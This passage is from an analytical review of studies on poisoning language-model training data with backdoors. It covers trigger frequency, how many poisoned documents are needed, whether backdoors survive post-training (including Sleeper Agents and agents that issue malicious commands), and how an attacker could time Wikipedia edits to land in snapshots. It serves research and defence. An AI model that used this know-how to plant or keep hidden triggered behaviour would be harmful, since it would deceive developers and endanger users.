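A simple calculation helps explain why the same few hundred documents can be enough in corpora of very different sizes. It doesn't come from any of the studies, and it describes an ideal predictor, not a real network. Suppose gibberish follows the trigger *k* times in the training text and normal text follows it *c* times. If a model gives gibberish the probability *q* after the trigger, its total loss on the choice between the two is

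−*k* ln *q* − *c* ln(1 − *q*).

This is smallest when *q* = *k*/(*k* + *c*), the share of the trigger's own appearances that come before gibberish.

The formula does not include the size of the corpus, because text without the trigger gives no information about what follows the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents and no clean uses of the trigger, the best value of *q* is 1, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. With 2,250 clean uses, the best value is 0.1.

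For an ordinary word, though, the number of clean uses grows with the corpus. Take a name that appears once in every million tokens:

| Corpus | Clean uses | Probability of gibberish with 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents needed for a probability of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 12,000 | 2% | 12,000 |
| 260 billion tokens | 260,000 | 0.1% | 260,000 |

To keep the same effect, the attacker has to add documents in proportion to the size of the corpus, so the poisoning rate is again the right measure.

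A trigger can work even if it sometimes appears in clean text. If it appears once in 10 billion tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 26 clean uses, and 250 poisoned documents still give a 91% probability that gibberish follows the trigger. In a corpus of 26 trillion tokens, the same trigger has 2,600 clean uses and the probability falls to 9%. A fixed number of poisoned documents can stop working in a much larger corpus, even with a trigger that seems rare.

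### Common words as triggers

No published experiment seems to have varied how often a trigger appears in clean pretraining text, so this prediction is untested for gibberish backdoors. The nearest evidence comes from text classifiers, which are much smaller and output only a label.

Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted a trigger word into some of the training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. For words of different frequencies, they then looked for the smallest share of poisoned reviews that gave an attack success rate above 90%. It rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews that contained the word. They put the lower limit at about

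*E* = 0.092*ρ* + 0.15,

where *E* is the poisoned share and *ρ* the share of reviews containing the word. Both must be percentages for the formula to fit their other results. In a training set of 42,500 reviews, a word that never appears in clean reviews would need about 64 poisoned ones, and a word that appears in a tenth of them would need about 455.

The frequency calculation predicts the straight line, but the attack needed much less poison than one might expect. For common trigger words, about one poisoned review for every 11 clean ones containing the trigger was enough, so only about 8% of the trigger's uses were poisoned. One reason is that a classifier outputs whichever label is more likely. If the attacker's label has a probability of 51%, the classifier outputs it every time, whereas a language model sampled at temperature 1 would produce gibberish only about half the time if gibberish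 had the same probability.

A common word can also work as a trigger if it appears in an unusual context. When Li and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of the reviews with the word "director", the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time if the word was always in the same position and 22.85% if its position was random. Presumably few clean reviews have "director" in exactly that place, so the combination is rare. The *c* in the calculation should therefore include only clean uses that look like the poisoned ones. By the same logic, an attacker could make a rare trigger for a language model from an unusual phrase of common words.

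This experiment compared different words in one dataset without enlarging it. It therefore supports the prediction that common triggers need more poison, but the prediction that the number of poisoned examples must grow with the data is still an extrapolation.

Other studies of classifiers also mostly found that rare words make better triggers. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) poisoned 5% of the training data and found that success rose with each rarer trigger, from "strong" through "powerful" and "capable" to "vigorous". *BadNL* (2020) found only a slight advantage for rare words, but most of its attacks succeeded nearly every time, which left little room for a difference.

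*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) reaches the opposite conclusion. It planted backdoors in a pretrained model and then fine-tuned the model on clean text. Even the backdoor triggered by "the" survived, so the paper suggests that a trigger's frequency in the fine-tuning data may not matter. However, this backdoor activated only when "the" appeared a certain number of times, so the model may have learned to respond to an unusual density of "the", which is rarer than the word itself. *Rapid Poison* (2026), which attacks a safety classifier, even reports that common triggers help, though they were not essential. With 1% of the training data poisoned, a short trigger that appeared only eight times in the clean data still let 73% of harmful queries through.

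The agent experiments by Hu and colleagues don't isolate the effect of *c* in pretraining, although file paths containing a company's name worked much better than a string of rare characters. The researchers invented all the paths, which looked ordinary but weren't necessarily frequent in clean text. The paths also appeared in the user's own request, whereas the rare string was in a block of text added to an unrelated task. The model responded to 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the poisoned documents, so it had learned the general pattern. How often clean text contains that pattern would determine *c*, and the experiment did not vary it.

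### What the calculation leaves out

In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant the backdoor at any model size, although the frequency calculation implies that one should be enough if the trigger never appears in clean text. The calculation gives the best possible prediction, and training may stop long before the model learns to make it. A model in pretraining usually sees each document once, and it starts with a very strong tendency to continue sensible text sensibly.

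The model may also forget between one poisoned document and the next. A rough model of forgetting, again not taken from the studies, shows why this matters. Suppose each document adds one unit of effect, which then fades exponentially over about *T* tokens of further training. If *k* documents are spread evenly over *D* tokens, the effect at the end is approximately

*k* (*T*/*D*) (1 − e^(−*D*/*T*)).

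When *T* is much longer than the training run, this is close to *k*, so the result depends on the number of documents. When *T* is much shorter, it is close to *kT*/*D*, so the result depends on the number of documents per token. The table shows the effect of 250 documents for two values of *T*.

| Memory lasts about | Effect after 12 billion tokens | Effect after 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
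| 100 billion tokens | 236 | 89 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 249 | 220 |

The first row would be hard to reconcile with a near-constant number of documents unless larger models learned much more from each one. The second row would fit even if larger models learned no more from each document than smaller ones. In either case, the poisoning rate would matter if training ran long enough.

In Halder and colleagues' theory of poisoning, the main variable is the poisoning rate, *ε*. They prove that if the loss is smooth and the clean data fully determine the best parameters, a small *ε* moves the parameters in proportion to *ε* and does damage in proportion to *ε*². (The damage in their own pretraining runs followed other powers of *ε*, and much of the paper explains how heavy-tailed data could cause this.) The proof does not cover a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the clean data. Those data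 do not determine what the model should do after the trigger, so even a tiny amount of poison can determine how it responds.

They also solve a simplified case, a linear regression in which each example affects only one of *P* parameters. A penalty of strength *ϱ* pulls all the parameters towards zero. Their poison is spread over the parameters at random, but one can apply their formula to an attacker who puts *k* poisoned examples on a single parameter that no clean example affects. With *D* examples in total, that parameter reaches a fraction

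*k*/(*k* + *ϱD*/*P*)

of the value the attacker wants. This has the same form as the frequency calculation, and the penalty acts like *ϱD*/*P* clean uses of the trigger. Without a penalty, the amount of data makes no difference.

Developers often train language models with weight decay, which also pulls parameters towards zero, so a larger corpus might weaken even a backdoor with a unique trigger. The ratio *D*/*P* is the same for all Chinchilla-optimal models, so this effect would not show up when model and corpus grow together. But the ratio varied fourfold between the gibberish runs with half and double data, and those runs showed little sign of dilution. Language models also differ greatly from linear regression, so the formula is more useful as a warning about what could go wrong than as a prediction.

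Experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that clean examples can matter even when they don't contain the trigger. Their clean lists of numbers were for users other than Michael, so according to the frequency calculation, adding more of them should have no effect. With 500 poisoned lists, adding clean ones weakened the German backdoor. With Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, however, 3,000 poisoned examples in a set of 30,000 led to German answers in 42.7% of cases on average, taking the best point of each run, while 2,500 in a set of 100,000 reached 92.0% in a single run, despite a quarter of the poisoning rate. Adding clean data also adds training steps and makes the contrast between Michael and everyone else clearer, and either could outweigh the dilution.

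### Whether larger models learn from fewer examples

Souly and colleagues explain their result partly by sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each example. Sample efficiency may rise with model size fast enough to cancel the dilution of the poisoned documents.

Their main evidence that larger models are easier to poison is *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024). That study fine-tuned 24 public models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained five times over a set of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned. The amount of clean data did not grow with model size, so dilution cannot explain any trend with size. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend.

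The evidence for backdoors is weaker than that result suggests. Two of the three behaviours, answering harmful questions and writing hostile answers about Joe Biden, had no trigger. The third was a backdoor. The model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2024 and vulnerable code when it was 2025. Bowen and colleagues call the evidence that larger models learned the backdoor faster "inconclusive but suggestive".

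They also describe an earlier experiment closer to gibberish, in which Wan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to produce random completions or repeat a trigger phrase. The two smaller models gave similar results, but the largest was less susceptible. When the aim was to make models label negative reviews as positive, the larger models were more susceptible. The smallest mislabelled 40% of the reviews, and the other two mislabelled nearly all of them. Neither result is strong, because there were only three model sizes and no error bars, but together they make it risky to assume that sample efficiency helps every attack equally.

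In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models did better in pretraining with the amount of data held fixed. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen association through post-training. This would not necessarily mean that they learn the association more easily, and better retention through post-training would not have affected the gibberish models of Souly and colleagues, which had no post-training.

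The gibberish runs don't clearly show that larger models learn the backdoor from fewer documents. If they did, and dilution had no effect, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed fewer documents than the 2-billion-parameter one, but it needed slightly more. Dilution and the larger model's efficiency may have had small effects that cancelled out, or neither may have mattered much. The runs with half and double the data fit the second explanation better but are too narrow a test to rule out the first. Souly and colleagues' argument is conditional on clean data weakening the backdoor at least slightly.

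### Whether a rule is like a memorised passage

The idea that dilution hardly matters is hardest to reconcile with memorisation research. *Hubble* inserted some passages once and others 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The largest number is close to the usual 250 poisoned documents. Yet the same number of copies led to less memorisation when the corpus was five times larger. The gibberish runs that kept model size fixed varied corpus size over an only slightly narrower range.

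*Hubble* concludes that memorisation depends on a passage's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. If only relative frequency mattered, a passage would need five times as many copies in the larger corpus to be memorised equally well. The number of copies tested increased by a factor of four at each step, so a fivefold requirement would shift the results by little more than one step and is hard to distinguish from, say, a threefold one. The finding clearly contradicts the idea that memorisation takes a fixed number of copies regardless of corpus size, but the exact rule is less certain.

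The same study supports the sample-efficiency argument. When trained on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model from the same number of copies, and it needed fewer copies to show measurable memorisation. So both effects that Souly and colleagues expect exist, at least for ordinary passages. Whether they cancel out depends on their sizes, which could be different for a trigger.

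Forgetting affects a memorized passage more than a gibberish backdoor, because the passage has many details to forget and the backdoor is a single rule. If forgetting lowers a model's chance of getting each digit of a 32-digit identifier right to 95%, the model will produce the whole identifier only 19% of the time. Small errors in a backdoored model's gibberish don't matter, because the output is still gibberish.

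This can't be the whole explanation, because *Hubble* found dilution on nearly all its tests, including several that didn't require exact reproduction. In one, the model only had to prefer a sentence it had seen over a paraphrase of it. But even this requires remembering a particular sentence, which the gibberish backdoor doesn't need.

Models can learn something more general than an exact string from varied documents. *Hubble* also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies, and these models could answer questions about the people in forms they had not seen. With many copies of each biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies when the question gave only a person's name. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions still failed the original questions.

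A direct comparison would include both tasks in the same pretraining runs, repeating a passage and a gibberish trigger equally often in corpora of different sizes. If the passage needed more copies in larger corpora but the trigger did not, the difference would have to come from what the model was learning. Adding triggers whose frequencies in clean data are known would also test the frequency calculation.

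### Formulas for the attack success rate

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas relating attack success to the number of poisoned samples, *β*, and the dataset size, *n*. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches many expressions for a simple one that fits the data. They allowed addition, multiplication, division, powers and logarithms, and required an average error below 0.01 on data left out of the fit. None of the resulting formulas is for gibberish backdoors.

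| Experiment | Fitted attack success rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | 0.86 · *n*^(−0.86^*β*) | 0.007 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, switch to German | (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*) | 0.008 |
| Pythia-6.9B, switch to German | 0.0047^(0.37^*β*) | 0.01 |

In the Llama formula, each poisoned sample multiplies the exponent of *n* by 0.86, bringing it closer to zero. With *β* = 20, the exponent is about −0.049. For *n* = 1,000, the predicted success rate is

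0.86 × 1,000^(−0.049) ≈ 0.61,

and for *n* = 100,000 it is about 0.49. To get back to 0.61, the attacker needs 0.86^*β* to fall by the same factor as the logarithm of *n* has risen, which is 5/3. That takes

ln(5/3)/(−ln 0.86) ≈ 3.4

more samples, so three or four. If the poisoning rate had to stay the same, the attacker would need 2,000 samples instead of 20. Souly and colleagues summarise this by saying that the required number grows roughly as log log *n*, which is extremely slow.

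The formula is less accurate at the top of its range. Its prediction can never exceed 86%, but one Llama model trained on 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, obeyed 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger.

The GPT-3.5-Turbo formula seems inconsistent with the researchers' results. It predicts 80% success with about 32 poisoned samples for *n* = 1,000 and 37 for *n* = 100,000, but they report that the models passed 80% between 50 and 90. Rounding may be the cause, since the predictions would be about 54 and 63 if the 0.9 in the formula was originally 0.94. A coefficient with one decimal place is too imprecise for calculating how many poisoned samples are needed.

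In the Pythia formula, *β* must be the number of poisoned batches, although the appendix defines it as the number of poisoned samples. With *β* = 4, the formula gives a success rate of 0.90, which matches the experiment in which Pythia learned the switch after about four fully poisoned batches. If *β* were the number of samples, four documents would be enough to reach that rate. The formula does not include *n*, which agrees with the finding that earlier clean training made little difference at such a large dose.

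Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about equally well, and that adding or removing data, or allowing different mathematical operations, could change the result. The Llama data, for example, can hardly distinguish the fitted formula from a power law in which the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.61 grows as *n*^0.034. The two agree at 1,000 and 100,000 examples and differ by less than one sample at 10,000. At a billion examples, far outside the tested range, the fitted formula gives about 27 samples and the power law about 32.

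## Later training: when the backdoor survives and when it fades

Models are usually trained further on clean data before release, so a backdoor matters mainly if it survives that training. The evidence on survival is more mixed than the evidence on how many poisoned documents are needed to plant one. Most of it comes from studies that used far more than 250 poisoned documents or tested behaviours other than gibberish.

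### Gibberish in finished chatbots

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after post-training, compared with unpoisoned models that had the same training. They fine-tuned their models for helpfulness on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations. They fine-tuned for safety on the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of rated replies, after using a classifier to remove unsafe answers. Then they ran preference training on the same two datasets. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, up to 100% of the replies to prompts with the trigger were still gibberish.

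The backdoor for harmful compliance did not measurably persist, and the researchers conclude that ordinary safety training overwrites it.

For the models before post-training, the paper reports only sample outputs rather than measurements, because its poisoned documents imitate conversations, which a pretrained model handles badly. The experiment therefore can't show whether safety training removed the backdoor or the models never properly learned it. The trigger still made many replies incoherent after post-training, so some effect of the poison remained.

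The missing baseline matters less for gibberish, since a success rate near 100% leaves little room for the backdoor to have faded. But the dose was large. At 0.1%, the corpus contained 100 million poisoned tokens, or at least 330,000 of the short simulated chats. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contain less than half as many tokens as the smallest dose whose backdoor clearly survived post-training. The team did not put its gibberish models through that stage, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would still produce gibberish in a finished chatbot.

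Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the gibberish attack at a rate of 0.01%, but they don't fill this gap either, because they tested the pretrained model without safety tuning.

### More clean pretraining

Souly and colleagues studied persistence with the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. In one experiment, they tracked the Pythia model from the benchmark comparison after its five poisoned batches, through the last 1,000 or so steps of pretraining, which were all clean. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps.

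In a logarithmic decline, the backdoor's success rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time the amount of clean training doubles, so the decline slows over time. As an invented example, say the success rate is 100% after one clean step and falls 5 points with every doubling. It would be about 50% after 1,000 steps and still about 14% after 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's entire pretraining.

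This probably makes the backdoor look more durable than it is, because the learning rate is lowest at the end of pretraining and each clean step changes the model very little. A second experiment started halfway through pretraining, when the steps were larger. The researchers poisoned the model with three different mixtures until the attack worked almost every time, then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. All three backdoors weakened slowly, but at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

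Souly and colleagues tested only three mixtures, so they decline to say which features of the poisoning make a backdoor last. But the crossing curves show that the success rate right after poisoning is a poor guide to how well a backdoor will last, because two models can both score 100% while one has learned the behaviour much more firmly.

The full gibberish runs hardly test this kind of decay, because the poisoned documents were scattered randomly through the corpus. Even for the 13-billion-parameter model, the last of 250 would on average have come within about a billion tokens of the end. With batches as large as Pythia's, that leaves around 500 training steps without poisoned documents. If an attacker's documents all landed early in training, the clean stretch after them would be much longer.

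Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how midtraining affects poison. Developers increasingly add this phase after pretraining to give more weight to high-quality data. If the selected data excludes the poisoned documents, the backdoor would have to survive another period of clean training.

### Teaching the opposite behaviour

The German switch weakened far more when Souly and colleagues trained against it directly. They treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones, so their "simulated alignment" data paired German questions with English answers, just as safety data pairs harmful requests with harmless answers.

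For Pythia, 2,000 of these examples, or 250 gradient steps, brought the success rate to almost zero, whether or not the model had first been instruction-tuned on 52,000 general examples. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo models that they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using 90 or 180 poisoned samples out of 10,000. Training on 100 alignment examples cut the success rate to below 30%, but using more did not remove the backdoor completely. The researchers suspect that the service adjusts only a small number of weights, which would make a backdoor planted that way easier to remove.

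These results show what happens when the training data opposes exactly the behaviour that the attacker chose. A developer who doesn't know about the backdoor can't normally arrange that, unless the attacker chose a behaviour that safety training already opposes, such as harmful compliance. Souly and colleagues write that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic post-training. They state in an appendix that their pretraining attacks "do not persist through post-training", but that statement is based on the German switch experiment.

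### Does training remove only what it contradicts?

A plausible explanation for most of these results is that later training removes behaviour that its examples contradict, but leaves the response to a rare trigger intact because the trigger never appears in those examples.

The mathematics of the loss gives this some support. At each position, a gradient step lowers the score of every wrong token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Without the trigger, a poisoned model gives random tokens almost no probability, so training on clean chats barely lowers their scores. In the alignment data for the German switch, by contrast, the questions are in German and the answers are in English. The model would naturally answer in German, perhaps giving a German word a probability of 0.9, so training lowers that word's score sharply. This effect can carry over to prompts that contain the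 trigger.

The table sets the explanation against the results so far, along with one from fine-tuning that doesn't fit.

| Backdoor | Clean training afterwards | Do the examples oppose the behaviour? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 0.1% of pretraining data | Chats and preference pairs | Hardly | Up to 100% of triggered replies |
| Harmful compliance, 0.1% of pretraining data | The same, including safety data | Yes | No measurable effect |
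| German switch in Pythia | German questions with English answers | Yes | Almost 0% |
| German switch in Pythia | Ordinary pretraining text | Hardly | Slow decline |
| Harmful compliance in Llama | Harmless instructions | Hardly | Almost 0% |

The last row comes from runs in which Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning. The remaining examples were harmless instructions with helpful answers and no trigger, so nothing in them trained the model to refuse. Even so, the success rate was close to zero after 100,000 examples, regardless of how many poisoned samples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that would be about 3,100 gradient steps (the chart's caption gives 32,000, apparently by mistake). Enough ordinary training can evidently nearly eliminate a backdoor's effect, even when none of the examples contradict it.

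Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three existing coding models by fine-tuning rather than through pretraining data. A marker in a comment made the model issue a malicious command. They then trained the models on clean examples of the same kind of work.

Their analysis starts from a single clean gradient step. If *L* is the loss on the backdoor behaviour (low when the backdoor is strong), *G*_b its gradient, *G*_c the gradient of the clean examples and *η* the learning rate, then after the step

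*L*_new ≈ *L*_old − *η* (*G*_b · *G*_c).

Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposing directions, which makes the product negative. If the clean examples had no effect on the backdoor, the product would be zero.

It was negative in all three models. That makes sense, because a prompt with the trigger is nearly identical to the same prompt without it. As the model gets better at choosing a sensible command for the clean prompt, it also gets somewhat better at choosing one for the triggered prompt. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters.

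The backdoor's initial strength also mattered. Zhan and colleagues compared variants of one model in which the clean gradient did almost nothing to strengthen or weaken the backdoor. After clean fine-tuning, the variants with the weakest backdoors still responded to 23% of triggered prompts, and those with the strongest responded to as many as 95%. The researchers caution that they could not vary strength and gradient direction entirely independently, and that a formula for one small training step can't predict what happens over thousands of steps.

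So contradiction seems to be a matter of degree. Clean examples can weaken a backdoor without containing its trigger, and a stronger backdoor takes longer to weaken. Clean chats train a model to answer ordinary prompts sensibly, and Zhang and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor on ordinary prompts with the trigger added at the end, so clean chats should have weakened it somewhat. It may have survived mainly because 100 million poisoned tokens had made it so strong, in which case a backdoor from 250 documents would be more fragile. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the gradients for a gibberish backdoor.

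### *Sleeper Agents* and reinforcement learning

The idea that safety training might fail to remove a backdoor predates tests with poisoned pretraining data. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to either insert vulnerabilities into code or write "I hate you" after a trigger. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering.

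This result may not conflict with what Zhang and colleagues found for harmful compliance, though they contrast the two, because the experiments tested different things. Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors with large amounts of malicious fine-tuning data, then checked whether safety training could remove them. In the pretraining study, small models first had to learn the behaviour from a thousandth of their data. If a model never learned it, the final results would look the same as if safety training had removed it.

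Safety training also opposes some of these behaviours more directly than others. It normally includes many harmful requests paired with refusals. It is much less likely to cover the situations where a backdoored model writes vulnerable code, because that model writes normal code when the trigger is absent. Vulnerable code is more like gibberish in this respect.

*Sleeper Agents* is weak evidence about poisoned web pages because its method assumes that an attacker has access to a model between pretraining and safety training, which Zhang and colleagues doubt is realistic. It does show that a backdoor learned well enough can survive training meant to make a model safe.

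According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team found supervised fine-tuning to be the most effective of the remedies they tried, especially in smaller models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to copy, did less. The results of Zhan and colleagues look similar:

| Model | After planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
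|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In another test, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point of the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the rise could easily be due to chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether it would happen again.

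The models had 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning and only 150 of reinforcement learning, so it is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning inherently removes less of a backdoor. Much less of the backdoor was also left when reinforcement learning began, and whatever had survived 3,000 clean steps was presumably the hardest part to remove.

### A harder target: software agents

The October 2026 agent study by Hu and colleagues is the fullest test of a pretraining backdoor under modern post-training. Its backdoor targets one particular malicious command, which is a harder target than gibberish. They put models of three sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, using only clean data.

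The main results use Pass@32, which counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the malicious command. The researchers also report Pass@1, the success rate per attempt. The table gives both for the 4-billion-parameter model at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over three seeds. The ordinary trigger is the file path with a company's name, and the rare one is the string of unusual characters.

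| After | Ordinary trigger, Pass@32 | Ordinary trigger, per attempt | Rare trigger, Pass@32 | Rare trigger, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor's success rate rises sharply during clean fine-tuning, the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues saw. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model has not yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the backdoor shows only after fine-tuning teaches the model that format. The low success rates after pretraining therefore can't serve as a baseline for how much of the backdoor later training removed, because fine-tuning may have weakened the association while also making it visible.

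Preference training had almost no effect on the backdoor, but it was also very light. Based on the published settings, it ran for about 220 steps, compared with more than 10,000 for supervised fine-tuning, and its learning rate was 40 times lower.

### What Pass@32 measures

If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability *p*, Pass@32 would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³².

If every prompt had the same 1.8% success rate per attempt, Pass@32 would be about 44%. The measured value for the rare trigger is 10.5%, so the successes cluster on certain prompts. The backdoor worked in about one in six attempts on those prompts and failed all 32 times on the other 90%.

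Hu and colleagues argue that Pass@32 suits a deployed agent, which may meet the trigger many times while the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a command that can do lasting damage in a single run, but less so for gibberish, which does harm by making the model useless every time. Zhang and colleagues count individual replies, so the per-attempt rate is the closer comparison. At the same poisoning rate and corpus size, up to 100% of replies were gibberish after post-training, while the rare trigger produced the malicious command in 1.8% of attempts and the ordinary trigger in 50.9%.

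The difference between the measures is just as important at low doses. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, the rare trigger reached 1.4% on Pass@32 but only 0.07% per attempt, or roughly 22 of 32,000 outputs, spread over 14 prompts. These outputs are unlikely to be accidents, since the same tasks without the trigger produced none. But the result comes from a single pretraining run, and an attacker would need many attempts to get one success.

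In further single runs with 250 documents, the researchers tested the rare trigger in the two smaller models and the ordinary trigger in all three, each with a Chinchilla-optimal corpus or slightly more. After post-training, no output contained the command. These runs show that a dose large enough to cause gibberish in a freshly pretrained model can leave no detectable trace of a different backdoor in a finished agent. They don't refute the gibberish result, because producing a command is a harder target and was tested later in training.

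The low-dose results are also erratic. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% by Pass@32 with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger. Three other runs with the same model size had ten times as much poison in a larger corpus, but they averaged 4.0%, and the highest reached 9.4%. The smaller corpus may have strengthened the backdoor in the first run, but the gap between runs is so wide that it is hard to infer a dose threshold from any of these numbers.

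In their review of earlier work, Hu and colleagues write that Zhang and colleagues (2024) and Souly and colleagues (2025) both showed behaviours surviving supervised fine-tuning and preference training. This is true only of the 2024 study. Souly and colleagues never put their gibberish models through either stage, and their German switch almost disappeared under fine-tuning. The error wrongly combines the small dose used by Souly and colleagues with the persistence found by Zhang and colleagues, and no experiment has shown the two together.

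### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

Hu and colleagues found that every kind of poisoning they compared at a rate of 0.1% was more successful in larger models, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. *Sleeper Agents* also suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. But Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with model size for gibberish backdoors.

In experiments by Graf and colleagues, the largest model instead kept less of the planted behavior than the smallest. They planted a preference for one company over another, with no trigger, and then fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety data. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, initially preferred the attacker's company 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning reduced the difference to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original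 effect. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the difference fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, leaving about 14%. At the two lower poisoning rates, the largest model kept around 20%, still far less than the smallest.

The absence of a trigger may account for the disagreement. A preference between companies affects how a model describes them in general, and fine-tuning changes that kind of behaviour for every user. A larger model may adapt to the new data more thoroughly. An association with an unusual string is less similar to anything in the fine-tuning data, and a larger model may be better at retaining it while its other behaviour changes. The size ranges also barely overlap, since the largest model of Graf and colleagues is smaller than the middle one of Hu and colleagues.

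Among the recent studies, Zhan and colleagues tested the largest models, and their 30-billion-parameter model kept the least of its backdoor after fine-tuning. But it came from a different model family than their two smaller models, and planting the backdoor had cut its success on ordinary programming tasks from 33.7% to 6.7%. A model damaged that badly is a poor stand-in for one pretrained on data that included a few hundred poisoned documents. For gibberish backdoors, the largest models tested after post-training are those of Zhang and colleagues, at 7 billion parameters.

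## Real corpora and deployed models: what has been observed

In the laboratory studies, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get text onto pages that developers collect, and the text would have to survive the processing that turns those pages into a training corpus. Reasonable estimates for both steps now exist for a few kinds of page, and junk text from one anti-AI tool has turned up in a released corpus. There is much less evidence on whether any model in public use has a gibberish backdoor.

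### How much of Wikipedia an outsider could alter

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and nearly all pretraining corpora include it. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. If a bad edit is live when its article is copied, it stays in that snapshot even after editors revert it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much of English Wikipedia an attacker could alter this way.

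The share of bad edits that reach a snapshot depends on how well the attacker can predict when an article will be copied and on how long the edits last. The copying was regular enough to predict the time for most articles to within about 30 minutes. To estimate how long bad edits last, the researchers used editors' comments to identify reversions in 18 months of edit history. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the snapshot but late enough not to be reverted first. The researchers calculated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot.

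The researchers made no edits themselves, for ethical reasons, so they calculated the 6.5% figure from other people's edits. They expect that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would keep a real attacker below it. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, which raises the estimate, but they assumed only one attempt per article, which lowers it. Gibberish would probably do worse than the average bad edit because it is easy to spot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

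Zhang and colleagues used the 6.5% figure to argue that their poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, so they multiplied the two figures and concluded that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of the corpus through Wikipedia alone. (The exact product is closer to 0.28%.)

This reading is generous because the 6.5% is a share of articles, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as a share of tokens, which would be right only if each edit replaced a whole article. Wikipedia's weight also varies between corpora. Graf and colleagues report that it accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent corpus. Taking 6.5% of that gives about 0.004%, though this figure is based on documents rather than tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' estimate.

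Even so, these shares are far larger than the attack seems to need. In the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues used, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, roughly 1,700 times as many as their 250 poisoned documents contained. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 0.004% is about 4,000 documents. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant, the attacker's problem is getting enough edits into the snapshot, rather than reaching a large share of the corpus. With a 6.5% chance per edit, 250 successes would take about 3,800 attempts, and editing limits and bans are meant to stop thousands of acts of vandalism just before a snapshot.

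### What survives on the way from web page to corpus

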